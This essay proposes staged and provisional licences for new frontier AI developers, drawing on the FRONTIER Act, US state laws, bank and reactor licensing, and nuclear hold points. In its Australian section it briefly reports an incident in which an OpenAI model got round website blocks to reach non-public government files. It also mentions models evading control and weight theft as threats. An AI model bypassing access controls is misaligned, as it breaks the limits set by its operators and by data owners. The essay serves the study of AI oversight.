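# Provisional, staged and scope-limited licences for new frontier AI developers

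## What is a staged licence, and which AI developers would it cover?

A licence is a permission that a company must hold before it may lawfully carry on an activity. Banks, airlines and nuclear plant operators all need one, and a regulator examines them before they can start operating. A staged licence expands what the holder may do in steps, as the holder meets set conditions. Legislators and researchers have proposed licences for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Staging matters most for a frontier developer with no safety record, because the regulator has little to judge it by except its plans.

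People often confuse licences with weaker regulatory tools. Registration identifies the companies active in a field, a reporting duty requires them to hand over information, and an audit has an outsider compare their conduct with a standard. Governments can back all of these with fines, but companies never have to wait for approval. Under a licence, a company may not proceed until the regulator gives permission, which the regulator can later narrow or withdraw. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Gregory Smith, 2024) does not clearly separate licensing from registration when it describes licensing as a system in which developers register with a government body that then imposes practices on them. But the paper also makes permission to deploy a model depend on verified safety evaluations, so its proposal is a licence in the strict sense.

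### The conditions and the two errors

A provisional licence expires after a set time unless the holder qualifies for a full licence, which has none of the special conditions placed on newcomers. A hold point is a defined point in a project, such as the start of a large training run, that the holder may not pass without the regulator's permission. Release criteria are the evidence, agreed in advance, that the regulator must accept before giving that permission. A scope limit caps what the holder may do, for instance how many people it may serve or how much training compute it may use (the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP). A staffing condition requires the holder to fill certain safety posts before it proceeds. Closer early inspection means the regulator checks a new developer more often and in more depth than an established one, as happens with new US banks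 in their first years (the de novo period). A capability milestone is a measured level of model ability that triggers a new review or new conditions. It can determine when any of these other measures begins or ends.

A regulator deciding whether to license a new developer can wrongly refuse a company that would have been capable and careful, or approve one that is not ready. A stricter standard lets fewer unready companies through but also keeps out more capable ones. The public hears about an accident at a licensed company but not about the products a refused company would have built, so a cautious official has reason to refuse too often. Governments that want AI investment push officials toward approval.

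Some invented numbers show why staging might help. If a ready newcomer with a full licence brings a benefit of 1, an unready one does harm of 9, and *p* is the regulator's estimate of the chance that the applicant is ready, then a full licence has an expected net benefit of *p* − 9(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is above 90%. A limited licence that keeps half of the benefit and a tenth of the harm has an expected net benefit of 0.5*p* − 0.9(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 64%. A regulator that can only grant or refuse a full licence would turn away every applicant between 64% and 90%, but one that can also grant a limited licence could let them start. The limited licence also has a higher expected net benefit than the full one for applicants between 90% and about 94%, so staging would restrict a few companies that would otherwise get a full licence.

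The calculation leaves out what the regulator learns while the company works under limits, which is a further reason to start with a limited licence. But the argument depends on the limits reducing harm by more than they reduce benefit, and not every condition will do that. For example, a cap on customers does not reduce the harm from a model stolen during training.

### The law in December 2026

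California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier AI, and none of them makes a developer wait for permission. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened its register. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, and no permission depends on their results.

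Congress has passed no equivalent. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes in a commentary supporting the bill that the House referred it to two committees. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

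The bill requires large developers to register, but not to obtain a licence. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement contains only names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives the official who receives it no power to reject it. The licences the bill does create are for the independent verification organisations that would assess the biggest developers.

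Its strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training of a model, its release, or its use inside the company before or without public release, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

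A provisional emergency order requires only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only with a new finding. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

An emergency order, like a hold point, stops work until certain criteria are met. At a hold point the developer must show that it is safe to go on, but under the bill, if the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. This difference matters a great deal for newcomers, because a company with no record has produced little evidence for either side to use. The warning system is also weakest for them. Every frontier developer must report its own critical incidents,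 but only verification organisations must refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, and only the very largest developers have to hire such an organisation.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as drafted, it would block some ways of introducing licensing. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing, incident reporting, or certificates or other approvals required to develop or release a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Federal agencies could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, unless another statute expressly referred to this section of the Act. A future licensing law could include that reference, but an agency relying on older powers would be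 limited to emergency orders when acting on that ground.

Australia has announced something nearer to conditions of entry. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the duties in the plan of 10 November:

- keep security controls over development and deployment;
- take responsibility for managing serious model risks;
- permit independent evaluations;
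- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- comply with standards as they change.

A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government announced the plan with its response to a June incident in which an OpenAI model got round website blocks and reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Both EconoTimes and White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describe obligations and enforcement but mention no approval that a company must obtain before it starts. The government has set no date for the legislation. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, published in July before the six duties were announced, reported that the government expected to bring a bill on AI standards to parliament in early 2027.

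Britain has no frontier AI statute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about an incident. A licence would normally fill several of the gaps by providing statutory access to models, controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, and a power to halt deployment.

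The government is reluctant to legislate even for testing. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, argued against such a law on the BBC on 6 December, and *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. According to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), he argues that a British law would do little to slow frontier development, which happens mostly in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to the technology it needs to defend itself. The government would rather seek international safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027.

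Reynolds's argument is a serious objection to rules for foreign products. It is weaker against a licence for a new company that trains its models in Britain, where the regulator could reach its staff and perhaps its computers. Still, a government that resists compulsory testing is unlikely to adopt licensing soon, since licensing requires more of everyone involved.

### Four hard cases

A licensing law would have to define which companies need a licence and which of those are newcomers. The FRONTIER Act has the most precise wording to try out. It sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

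| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report with each new deployment; critical incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $50 million **and** at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries, normally quarterly, of risks from internal use |
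| Very large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The revenue and spending totals include affiliates and cover the 36 months before the first day of each calendar month. Spending counts regardless of how the company accounts for it. The Department of Commerce could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them.

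Both of the bill's upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a lab that has trained a model past 10²⁶ operations and spent $12 billion stays in the bottom tier if its revenue is only $10 million. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", and some early commentary credited the spending test with catching such labs, but the bill text does not support that. A lab in the bottom tier must report critical incidents and publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. If it keeps the model in-house, it has not deployed it and owes no transparency report. It also needs no framework, audit or registration, and does not have to send summaries of the risks from internal use.

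King identified this flaw in the very large tier and proposes that meeting either threshold should be enough. The large tier has the same flaw, and it matters more for newcomers there. But under an either/or test in that tier, any company past the compute line with $50 million of revenue would count as large, however little it spent. Dropping the revenue test from the large tier would be cleaner.

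Revenue also arrives late, so duties that grow with commercial size are lightest for a newcomer when outsiders know least about it. Suppose the bill has been law for some years and a lab finishes training its first frontier model in June 2029, having spent $2 billion. It launches the model on 1 September and takes in $20 million a month. Its revenue passes $50 million during November, so it becomes a large developer on 1 December and has 90 days to publish a framework, arrange an audit and register. The deadline is 1 March 2030, about nine months after training and six months after release.

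A new subsidiary of an established company gets the opposite treatment. Because affiliates' figures count, a month-old subsidiary of a group with $100 billion of revenue and $15 billion of AI spending lands in the top tier almost as soon as it begins to train a frontier model. (The drafting has a hole here. The definition of an affiliate covers control "through an intermediary" and leaves out direct control, so on a literal reading a subsidiary that the parent owns directly might not count. A court would probably read direct control in.)

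A regulator issuing staged licences could not tell whether a subsidiary is new or established just by adding up the group's money. The parent's record is informative only if the subsidiary uses the parent's security, testing methods and safety staff. Treating every subsidiary as established gives newcomers a reason to sell themselves to a licence holder, while treating every subsidiary as new makes an experienced company start the stages again whenever it reorganises.

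The bill is least clear about a firm that fine-tunes (further trains) a model someone else built. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. On a broad reading, a start-up that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²¹ of its own, one part in 300,000, has trained a frontier model and so becomes a frontier developer. On a narrow reading, only a company's own computing counts. A firm could then add 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to another company's model built with 0.9 × 10²⁶, and neither company would be a frontier developer, even though the combined total is well past the threshold.

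The broad reading covers firms that only changed a model's tone, while the narrow reading misses a firm that used modest computing to give a model a dangerous skill. A regulator would learn more from comparing the model's abilities before and after the work than from either count. The emergency powers are wider, since an order extends by default to fine-tuned versions of a model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

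The last case is an old company that suddenly scales up, such as a phone maker with $200 billion of revenue that has never built a large model. It already meets both revenue tests, so its tier depends only on its spending, and a company of that size could spend $1 billion on AI in a few months. But the spending test uses a 36-month total, which ignores how quickly the money was spent. A company that spent $1.2 billion evenly over three years is in the same tier as one that spent it all in the past six months, although the second has had a sixth of the time to build a safety team. A very large developer that goes from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations also stays in the same tier. For developers in that tier, the bill partly addresses the problem by requiring verification organisations to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier favourable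 assessment.

### When is a developer new?

The simplest way to decide which developers are new would be to count the years since each company was founded. The date is easy to check, and with a fixed period the company knows when the extra conditions should end. But an established phone maker would count as experienced on its first day of frontier training, and so would a lab that had spent five years on small models. Counting from the first frontier training run would fix most of this problem. However, a company can go three years without doing anything that tests its safety procedures, so the time elapsed would not show whether they work.

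A rule based on growth would cover the phone maker. The regulator might impose newcomer conditions on any developer whose planned training run is ten times larger than any it has run under supervision. The rule would need a minimum size, or it would also cover a university group moving from a tiny model to a small one. It would also treat established developers as newcomers every time the whole field scaled up, which might suit a particular project but is a poor way to define a new company. And it can miss gains in ability that come from better methods rather than more computing.

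A capability milestone comes closest to what regulators worry about. Under this rule, a developer is new at a given level of ability until it has handled a model at that level under supervision, even if other companies reached the level long ago. The lab without revenue, the fine-tuner and the phone maker all count as new, and so does the subsidiary unless it can show that it uses its parent's safety systems. King suggests something similar for the FRONTIER Act, in which high scores on benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce would be a second way for a model to count as a frontier model.

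The weakness is that nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists, and Smith points out that even leading developers have discovered new capabilities after training and release. A developer might also choose not to test thoroughly. So a regulator would still need to use planned computing or spending as an early, rough signal of who must apply. The first crossing of a milestone could then decide which conditions apply. Age would play only a small part, as a minimum period for closer inspection.

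All of this assumes that regulators license developers, not individual models. The case for doing so is strong, because much of the danger comes before there is a finished model to approve. Smith gives the example of another country stealing a model from a poorly secured computing cluster. The protections against theft or escape, such as network security, people with the authority to stop a run and a practised response to incidents, also belong to the company and serve every model it trains. Developers revise their models often, so a separate licence for each version would either create a queue or become a formality. Licensing individual models does have the appeal that a regulator can test a definite product. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, compared independent model testing with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, Business Quarter reports,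 but aviation authorities certify the airline as well as the aircraft.

A good company can still train a dangerous model, and a clean record with weaker systems is little evidence that a much stronger one will be safe. A developer licence therefore needs model-specific hold points at the start of large training runs and at capability milestones. Regulators also hesitate to withdraw a company's only licence, because doing so stops all of its work. Staging lets them impose a smaller penalty, such as returning the company to its previous limits until it has fixed the fault.

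## What should a provisional licence allow, and how should it end?

The more a provisional licence allows, the harder it usually is for the regulator to end it. A bank with £50,000 of deposits can repay all its customers in a day, but few officials would want to close a reactor that already supplies a city with electricity. Banks and reactors have started out on restricted or provisional licences, and experience with them covers most of the choices a regulator of AI developers would face.

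### Mobilisation in Britain

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) licenses new banks together with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the Bank offers mobilisation as an optional first stage. This stage suits start-ups that need more time or money to finish setting up. An established foreign bank opening a British subsidiary may not need it.

Before applying, a company tells the regulators which route it wants and shows them its plan. They let it use mobilisation only if they think it can finish within 12 months. If they approve the application, the company becomes an authorised bank and appears on the public register, but it may not hold more than £50,000 of deposits in total. It must already meet the statutory minimum standards for banks and a capital requirement that is usually lower than the one it will face later. The authorisation letter lists the conditions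 for leaving mobilisation, which the bank can meet in any order. During this stage, the bank sends the regulators progress reports and monthly board papers.

The stage works because a bank can finish some parts of itself later than others.

| Part of the bank | On entering mobilisation | On leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Complete | Complete |
| Capital and liquidity | Meets the requirement set for this stage | Meets the full requirement |
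| Governance | Framework complete; chair, chief executive and usually a finance chief in post | All key senior managers in post, normally with at least two independent directors |
| Risk controls | Nearly final, with the necessary controls in place | Complete |
| Recovery and continuity plans | Nearly final | Complete, with a credible analysis of how the bank could close while solvent |
| IT systems | Outline of how the bank will build and test them | Complete |
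| Outsourcing | Outline, with suppliers identified | Complete |
| Policies and procedures | Planned, not yet required | Complete |

A new bank has its funding, business plan and senior leaders in place before it builds most of its systems. That order makes sense for a bank because unfinished IT can do little damage while deposits stay under £50,000.

To leave, the bank applies to have the cap lifted and sends evidence that it has met every condition. It must apply at least three months before the 12 months run out, so it has about nine months to meet the conditions. The Bank of England warns that new banks often underestimate how long they will need, especially for IT. If a bank runs out of time or falls short of the standard, the regulators may take steps to remove its authorisation, or the bank may ask them to cancel it. The regulators do not normally allow more time, but they will consider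 delays outside the bank's control.

The timetable is flawed because a bank could apply on time, do everything right and still have no answer when its 12 months end. The regulators usually need at least three months to assess an application, and the law gives them six, or 12 if the application is incomplete.

### How the Bank of London got out

The Bank of London entered mobilisation on 7 October 2021 and left it almost 16 months later, on 3 February 2023, without the capital it had told the PRA it held. RegAlert's *PRA fines The Bank of London and Oplyse Holdings £2m* (2026) reproduces the PRA's notice of 23 March 2026 on the case.

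One exit condition required the bank to have enough capital to trade for a year without new investment. In July 2022 the bank calculated that it needed £38 million: a regulatory requirement of £19 million, a buffer of £2.1 million and an expected first-year loss of £16.9 million. On 5 January 2023 the PRA approved the exit, subject to proof that the money was in place, for which it requested a copy of a bank statement, the official form for an issue of shares, and board minutes.

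On 20 January a senior executive sent a statement of the client account at the bank's law firm, showing £20.5 million from four investors. The covering email wrongly described it as a copy of a bank statement. With the £17.75 million on the bank's December balance sheet, that made £38.25 million. The PRA pointed out that losses in January might have taken the total below £38 million, so the bank promised another £1 million from its parent company and sent papers showing the payment. The PRA then lifted the restrictions.

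When the cap came off on 3 February, none of the new money had reached the bank. The law firm was holding £20.5 million for the investors, who had agreed to release it only when the whole funding round was complete. The bank had roughly £17 million, going by its December balance and January losses, which was less than half of the £38 million and below even the basic requirement of £19 million. The investors waived their condition on 28 February, and the £20.5 million arrived that day. The extra £1 million never came. Executives later told each other that the bank had been in "self-imposed mobilisation" until the cash arrived, but nobody told the PRA.

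The PRA's investigators found five falsified documents from this period. Two were account statements, one showing the £1 million payment and the other showing a £10 million payment to the parent from an investor that had not made it. The parent did receive £10 million on 29 March, but from an existing shareholder. The third was a set of emails telling the law firm to transfer the money to the bank. The last two, a letter from an investor and an email from a consultant, supported counting £6 million as capital in December 2022, before the parent had received it.

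The £20.5 million statement did not show that the money belonged to the bank. Better forgery detection would not have been enough, because the law firm really did hold that sum and the PRA does not list the statement among the falsified documents. The PRA had asked for a bank statement but accepted something else. Insisting on a statement of the bank's own account would have helped, although an executive willing to forge a law firm's statement might have forged that too. The surest check would have been to confirm the balance directly with the institution that held the bank's account. The PRA could also have asked for the investment agreement, which contained the release condition and which it first saw during its investigation.

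A later check would have been easier still. In September 2023 the PRA asked for a verified history of the bank's capital, and in November the bank repeated the false dates, although the public companies register showed the true ones by then. The PRA began to uncover the deception in March 2024, when it noticed that £6 million of capital the parent had counted in February appeared in another return as cash due by the end of March.

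The PRA judged that the breaches deserved a £12 million fine, but reduced it to £2 million because the companies showed that the full amount would cause them serious financial hardship. The reduced fine was less than the group had been losing each month. Many newcomers are short of cash, so a regulator cannot count on fines to keep them honest, and the power to restore the cap is a more credible threat.

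An AI developer's equivalent of the law firm's statement might be a genuine safety test of a different version of the model. A regulator should get test results directly from the evaluator and computing records directly from the data centre. It should also have a way to confirm which model the evaluator tested.

### Australia's restricted licence

Australia introduced a similar stage in 2018. A company with a restricted licence could do limited banking business for up to two years while it prepared for a full licence. Two of the new banks later gave up banking. Xinja announced its exit in December 2020, and Volt announced its own in June 2022 after failing to raise enough money. Both had moved from restricted to full licences in 2019, so the special limits no longer applied when they failed. Both returned their customers' deposits.

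The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) began reviewing its approach in August 2020, before either bank had closed. After consultation, APRA (2021) kept the two-year limit and the A$2 million cap on protected deposits, and confirmed that it would set clearer expectations for product launches and put more emphasis on preparing for a possible exit. A restricted bank must now make a limited launch before getting a full licence. In this launch, it offers deposit accounts mainly to its staff and their families and friends, because APRA thinks deposits will be easier to return if every depositor has a personal connection to the bank.

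Some respondents wanted a higher cap so that banks could test their market. APRA refused because the launch is meant to prove that the bank's operations are ready for the public. That aim is sensible, but such a launch would probably not have exposed Volt's money problem. The exit planning is more relevant to both failures. APRA also said it might keep deposit limits on a bank for a while after granting a full licence.

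A small release by a new AI developer could likewise show that the company can detect misuse and fix a faulty model, but not that investors will still be funding its security team two years later.

APRA expects a restricted bank to get a full licence within two years or leave banking, and says it will not let a bank keep a "shell licence". It allows extensions only in exceptional circumstances, and gives the example of a company delayed by APRA's own suspension of licensing.

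### Britain's plan for provisional licences

The British government wants to create something similar for financial companies outside banking and insurance. HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) proposes licences of up to 18 months for companies that the FCA does not yet authorise. An applicant would have to meet the usual minimum standards only for that period, so it would need enough money and staff to last until the licence ends. The FCA would limit the amount and type of business the company could do and would supervise it more closely than a similar fully licensed company.

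The plan covers the ending in more detail than the mobilisation rules do. When applying, a company would have to show that it could wind down in an orderly way. If it had no full licence when the period ended, its permission would expire automatically and it would have to close its remaining products with the FCA's help. A company could get an extension only if it had applied in good time, had cooperated and was still waiting for the FCA's decision.

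The Treasury would also probably exclude products whose harms may appear only after the licence has ended, such as pension advice, because 18 months without problems would be poor evidence that the advice was good.

Parliament has not yet passed the necessary law. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, a minister told the House of Lords that clauses 29 and 30 create the provisional licence and clause 21 shortens regulators' deadlines for deciding on new firms and some other applications. The bill went to the Commons in September 2026, and UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) showed it still in committee there at the end of November.

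### Reactors that stayed provisional

American nuclear licensing offers a warning about extending provisional licences. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors until 1975, gave some early ones provisional operating licences that allowed them to sell power. *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactor Operating Licenses*, a list from its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, marks six reactors that had received provisional licences and were still licensed to operate in September 2024: Dresden 2, Ginna, Monticello, Nine Mile Point 1 and the two units at Point Beach. A 2017 edition also marked Oyster Creek and Palisades.

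Some of these reactors operated under provisional licences for more than a decade. Ginna, in New York State, began on one in 1969 and received its full licence in 1984. Dresden 2, in Illinois, also began in 1969 but didn't receive its full licence until 1991. The delays were partly because safety standards had changed since the plants were designed. In 1977 the NRC began a long review of older reactors against newer standards, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island then took up much of its staff's time.

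The plants could keep running because of a general rule in American administrative law. If the holder of a licence applies for a new one in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. The rule protects companies from slow officials, but it also lets an agency keep a company on a provisional licence indefinitely by not deciding. A provisional AI licence in the United States could also continue indefinitely in this way unless Congress wrote an exception.

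The long wait had a benefit, because Ginna and Dresden 2 kept producing electricity while the NRC could still inspect them and order changes. But the provisional licence no longer served its purpose, since the owners could sell power without qualifying for a full licence, and refusing them one would have meant closing a working plant.

### Lapse, conversion or extension

A provisional licence needs a rule for what happens if the period ends before the regulator has decided. The permission can lapse, it can turn into a full licence, or the regulator can extend it. None of the four schemes converts it to a full licence automatically. Under the Treasury's plan, it would lapse. The reactors' permissions were in effect extended repeatedly. Mobilisation and the Australian licence fall between lapse and extension, because the holder is supposed to qualify or leave, but the regulator may have to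 act to remove a holder that does neither.

The invented numbers from the earlier comparison can show when each rule makes sense. The benefit was 1, the harm was 9, and a limited licence kept half of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. Suppose the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is ready. Letting the licence lapse is worth 0, converting it to a full licence is worth −1, and extending it within its limits is worth 0.22. Extension looks best, which may be why regulators drift into it.

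But a missed deadline is evidence about the company. Suppose 20% of ready companies and 90% of unready ones fail to qualify in time. A company that misses the deadline then has about a 47% chance of being ready, down from 80%. An extension is now worth about −0.24, so the licence should lapse. If the regulator caused the delay, the missed deadline is no evidence against the company, so the chance stays at 80% and an extension is still right. This supports the Treasury's rule of granting extra time only when the decision is late.

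The result depends on a realistic deadline. If half of all ready companies miss it, perhaps because the work always takes longer than they expect, the chance falls only to about 69% and an extension is still slightly better than a lapse. Too short a deadline would push out capable newcomers or force the regulator to grant so many exceptions that nobody would take the deadline seriously.

Automatic conversion would prevent a regulator from blocking a newcomer by doing nothing, but it would give the widest permission to the companies the regulator had examined least. It would also reward a developer for submitting a large number of documents just before the deadline. Extending the provisional licence within its existing limits would protect the company from delay at much lower risk, and a court could order the regulator to decide.

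### Terms for an AI developer

A provisional AI licence might last 18 months, with the application for a full licence due after 12. The regulator would then have six months to decide, which removes the flaw in the mobilisation timetable. If the regulator missed that deadline, the developer could continue within its existing limits until it got a decision. If the developer missed the application deadline, the licence would lapse. A longer period would be hard to justify, because a company may train several models in two years and the regulator would be judging the later ones against a plan written for the first.

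The licence has to allow enough work to produce evidence. A developer that may only write policies will have nothing else to show when its licence expires. It needs to train at least one substantial model, test it and probably offer it to a limited group of users, under restrictions that serve the same purpose as the bank's deposit cap.

A developer would need to build up its operations in a different order from a new bank. A new bank can leave its IT until last because it holds almost no deposits, but a thief could steal a developer's model during training, before the company has any customers, by copying its weights (the numbers the model has learned). The developer therefore needs working network security, control over who can copy the weights, a way to stop a training run, and people responsible for all three before its first large run begins. It can add customer support, billing and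 the capacity to monitor millions of users later.

A provisional licence should not allow developers to publish model weights, at least for models near the frontier. Nobody can recall the copies when the licence ends, and the harm may come years later. This restriction would parallel the Treasury's exclusion of slow-acting products.

### Closing a failed developer

A bank that closes in good order returns its deposits and leaves little danger behind, but a failed AI developer still has its models. These may be its most valuable asset, so whoever manages the insolvency will want to sell them to the highest bidder, which might be a company that could not get a licence itself. The security staff may already have left, and the data centre's operator may be threatening to cut the developer off for not paying.

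Nuclear licensing is a better guide here than banking. When an American reactor shuts down for good, the owner keeps a licence and its duties until the NRC ends the licence, so someone remains responsible for the fuel. While the plant is still running, the owner must also arrange funding for dismantling it. An AI licence could separate permission from responsibility in the same way. When it lapsed, the developer would lose the right to train models or take on customers, but it would still have to guard the weights until the regulator accepted that they had been deleted or passed to a safe custodian.

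That duty depends on knowing where the weights are. Copies may be on training clusters, in backups, on the servers that run the model for customers and with outside partners. The developer should keep a list of them from the start, because it would be hard to reconstruct after most of the engineers had left. On closure, the developer could, with the regulator's approval, sell a model to a company already licensed for models of that ability. If it found no suitable buyer, an independent custodian could hold one encrypted copy, with the key split so that no single person could open it, and the developer would delete the rest.

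Deleting everything would be simpler and would leave nothing to steal. But it would destroy evidence if the model had been involved in an accident, and the regulator could never be certain that no copy survived. A reasonable rule would be to keep a sealed copy while it is needed for an investigation or court case, and then delete that too. Limiting sales to licensed buyers lowers the price that creditors can expect and may make investors less willing to fund a newcomer.

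The developer also needs a reserve to pay for closure. If guarding the weights and running a reduced service cost $5 million a month and closure took four months, it would need $20 million after its other money had run out. The Bank of London's case shows why the company should not hold that reserve itself. The bank had calculated that it needed £4.45 million to close while solvent, but it had lent its parent £16.6 million and ended 2023 with too little free cash to cover that. In January 2024 its executives reasoned that they could count money already pledged as collateral, and they did not tell the PRA. An independent trustee should hold an AI developer's reserve, in an account that the regulator can check directly and the parent company cannot borrow from.

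Customers need protection from a sudden shutdown, which could break all the products built on the developer's model at once. During the provisional period, contracts should not run beyond the end of the licence, and customers should know that the service may stop. A hospital or power company should not depend on the model without a tested alternative. If the developer fails financially, it could serve existing customers for perhaps 90 days, with its safety monitoring still running, while they export their data and move to another supplier.

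The same arrangement would be wrong if the regulator ended the licence because the model was dangerous. The service might have to stop within hours, and a promise to keep it running for 90 days would give the regulator a reason to hesitate. So the closure plan should also name another supplier that could take over the most important customers at short notice. The regulator should see and test that plan before it grants the provisional licence.

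## How would hold points work in training and release?

British nuclear regulators have described in detail how they use hold points, at which work stops until they give permission. Much of their system would suit a developer moving from small models to large ones.

### Two kinds of nuclear hold point

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Each licence carries 36 standard conditions, and some let ONR forbid a step until it gives written consent. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, calls these "primary powers". An operator that disregards one commits an offence.

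Other hold points come from the operator's own procedures. The licence requires an operator to write arrangements for controlling construction, modifications and testing, and the operator can choose to let ONR hold particular activities under those arrangements. These "derived powers" have no basis in statute. If an operator ignores one, ONR has to consider using its primary powers or taking other enforcement action. ONR accepts this limitation because the primary powers are inflexible and often more than a job needs, while an operator can revise its own arrangements as the project changes. For less important work, ONR can release a derived hold point by email or in the minutes of a meeting.

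Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, has both kinds. In July 2023 ONR used the licence to require the company to get ONR's consent before installing the first reactor vessel. Moving the vessel out of its on-site store was the first step of the installation, and ONR (2025) noted that one of the company's own numbered hold points also controlled the move. For the pumping station, ONR instead released construction with an "agreement", the usual instrument for a derived power.

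A regulator has little reason yet to trust a new AI developer to stop at its own hold points. The licence should therefore set hold points before the developer's first large training run, first internal use and first public release, with penalties for proceeding without approval. Once the developer has stopped as required a few times, the regulator could leave smaller decisions to the developer's own procedures. A staged licence could widen in this way as well as through higher size limits.

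### Who decides, and on what evidence

An operator usually proposes its hold points in advance and lists them in a schedule for the site. ONR should agree with the operator how it will release each one and by what criteria. The operator then supplies its evidence, typically in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a given activity is safe enough in a given setting. The operator's own safety committee should approve the case before ONR formally receives it. ONR normally advises operators to allow three months for its review, though a large or poor submission can take longer.

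A lead inspector plans the review, takes advice from specialists and sometimes inspects the site to see whether the operator is ready. A more senior official with delegated authority to do so then accepts or rejects the resulting report. In exceptional cases, such as a decision that the operator is likely to challenge, at least two further officials give written opinions. ONR bars them from conferring until all of them have replied, to guard against groupthink. The decision needs the support of every one of them.

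Two smaller rules would be useful for AI. ONR warns inspectors that an operator may split a project into minor proposals that would deserve more attention if they arrived together. A developer could likewise split one large training run into several modest ones, so a regulator should add up all the work that goes into a model. ONR also warns against meeting an operator too early or too often, because the operator may assume that inspectors have accepted a draft and the inspectors may lose their independence. This is harder to avoid with a newcomer, which needs more advice than an experienced company.

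### Why ONR stops work before there is any radiation

Most construction work involves no radioactive material, but ONR still places hold points on some of it, mainly because early work can rule out safer options later. If a reactor's foundations are badly designed, the operator may argue after the building is up that correcting them would cost more than the safety gain is worth. An early hold point lets ONR judge the design while the operator can still change it cheaply.

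ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) separates the licence from permission to build. ONR can grant a site licence well before construction, and prefers to, because the site then comes under the licence's conditions. The operator does not need its full pre-construction safety report to get the licence, but must have one before it starts building anything that matters for nuclear safety. Hinkley Point C got its licence in November 2012 and ONR's consent to pour the first concrete that mattered for nuclear safety in March 2017. That consent covered the "technical galleries", mostly underground structures that, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C*, connect services such as cooling water and electricity. ONR (2017) stated that the consent did not cover the rest of the construction.

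A new reactor usually passes through these stages, with hold points at the most important:

1. The operator places the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety.
2. It installs the main equipment and tests it without radioactive material.
3. It brings nuclear fuel onto the site and continues testing.
4. It starts the first self-sustaining chain reaction, known as first criticality.
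5. It raises the power in steps until the reactor is in full operation.

ONR's *LC21*, a guide to the licence condition on testing new plant, also requires the operator to record the results of every test. The operator may not put the plant into normal operation until it has considered a report on the relevant stage and a safety case that takes account of the test results. The operator should also identify the safety features that it cannot test without radioactive material, so that everybody knows what is still unproven when the fuel arrives.

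American regulators used to divide the last stages more sharply. In the 1980s the NRC commonly licensed a new reactor first for tests at up to 5% of full power, and its commissioners decided separately on full power. A reactor at 5% produces much less heat and builds up less radioactive material, so the NRC could allow these tests before it had reviewed the plans for evacuating the surrounding area. (The newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, had combined licences, and the NRC's main final decision came before the operator loaded fuel.)

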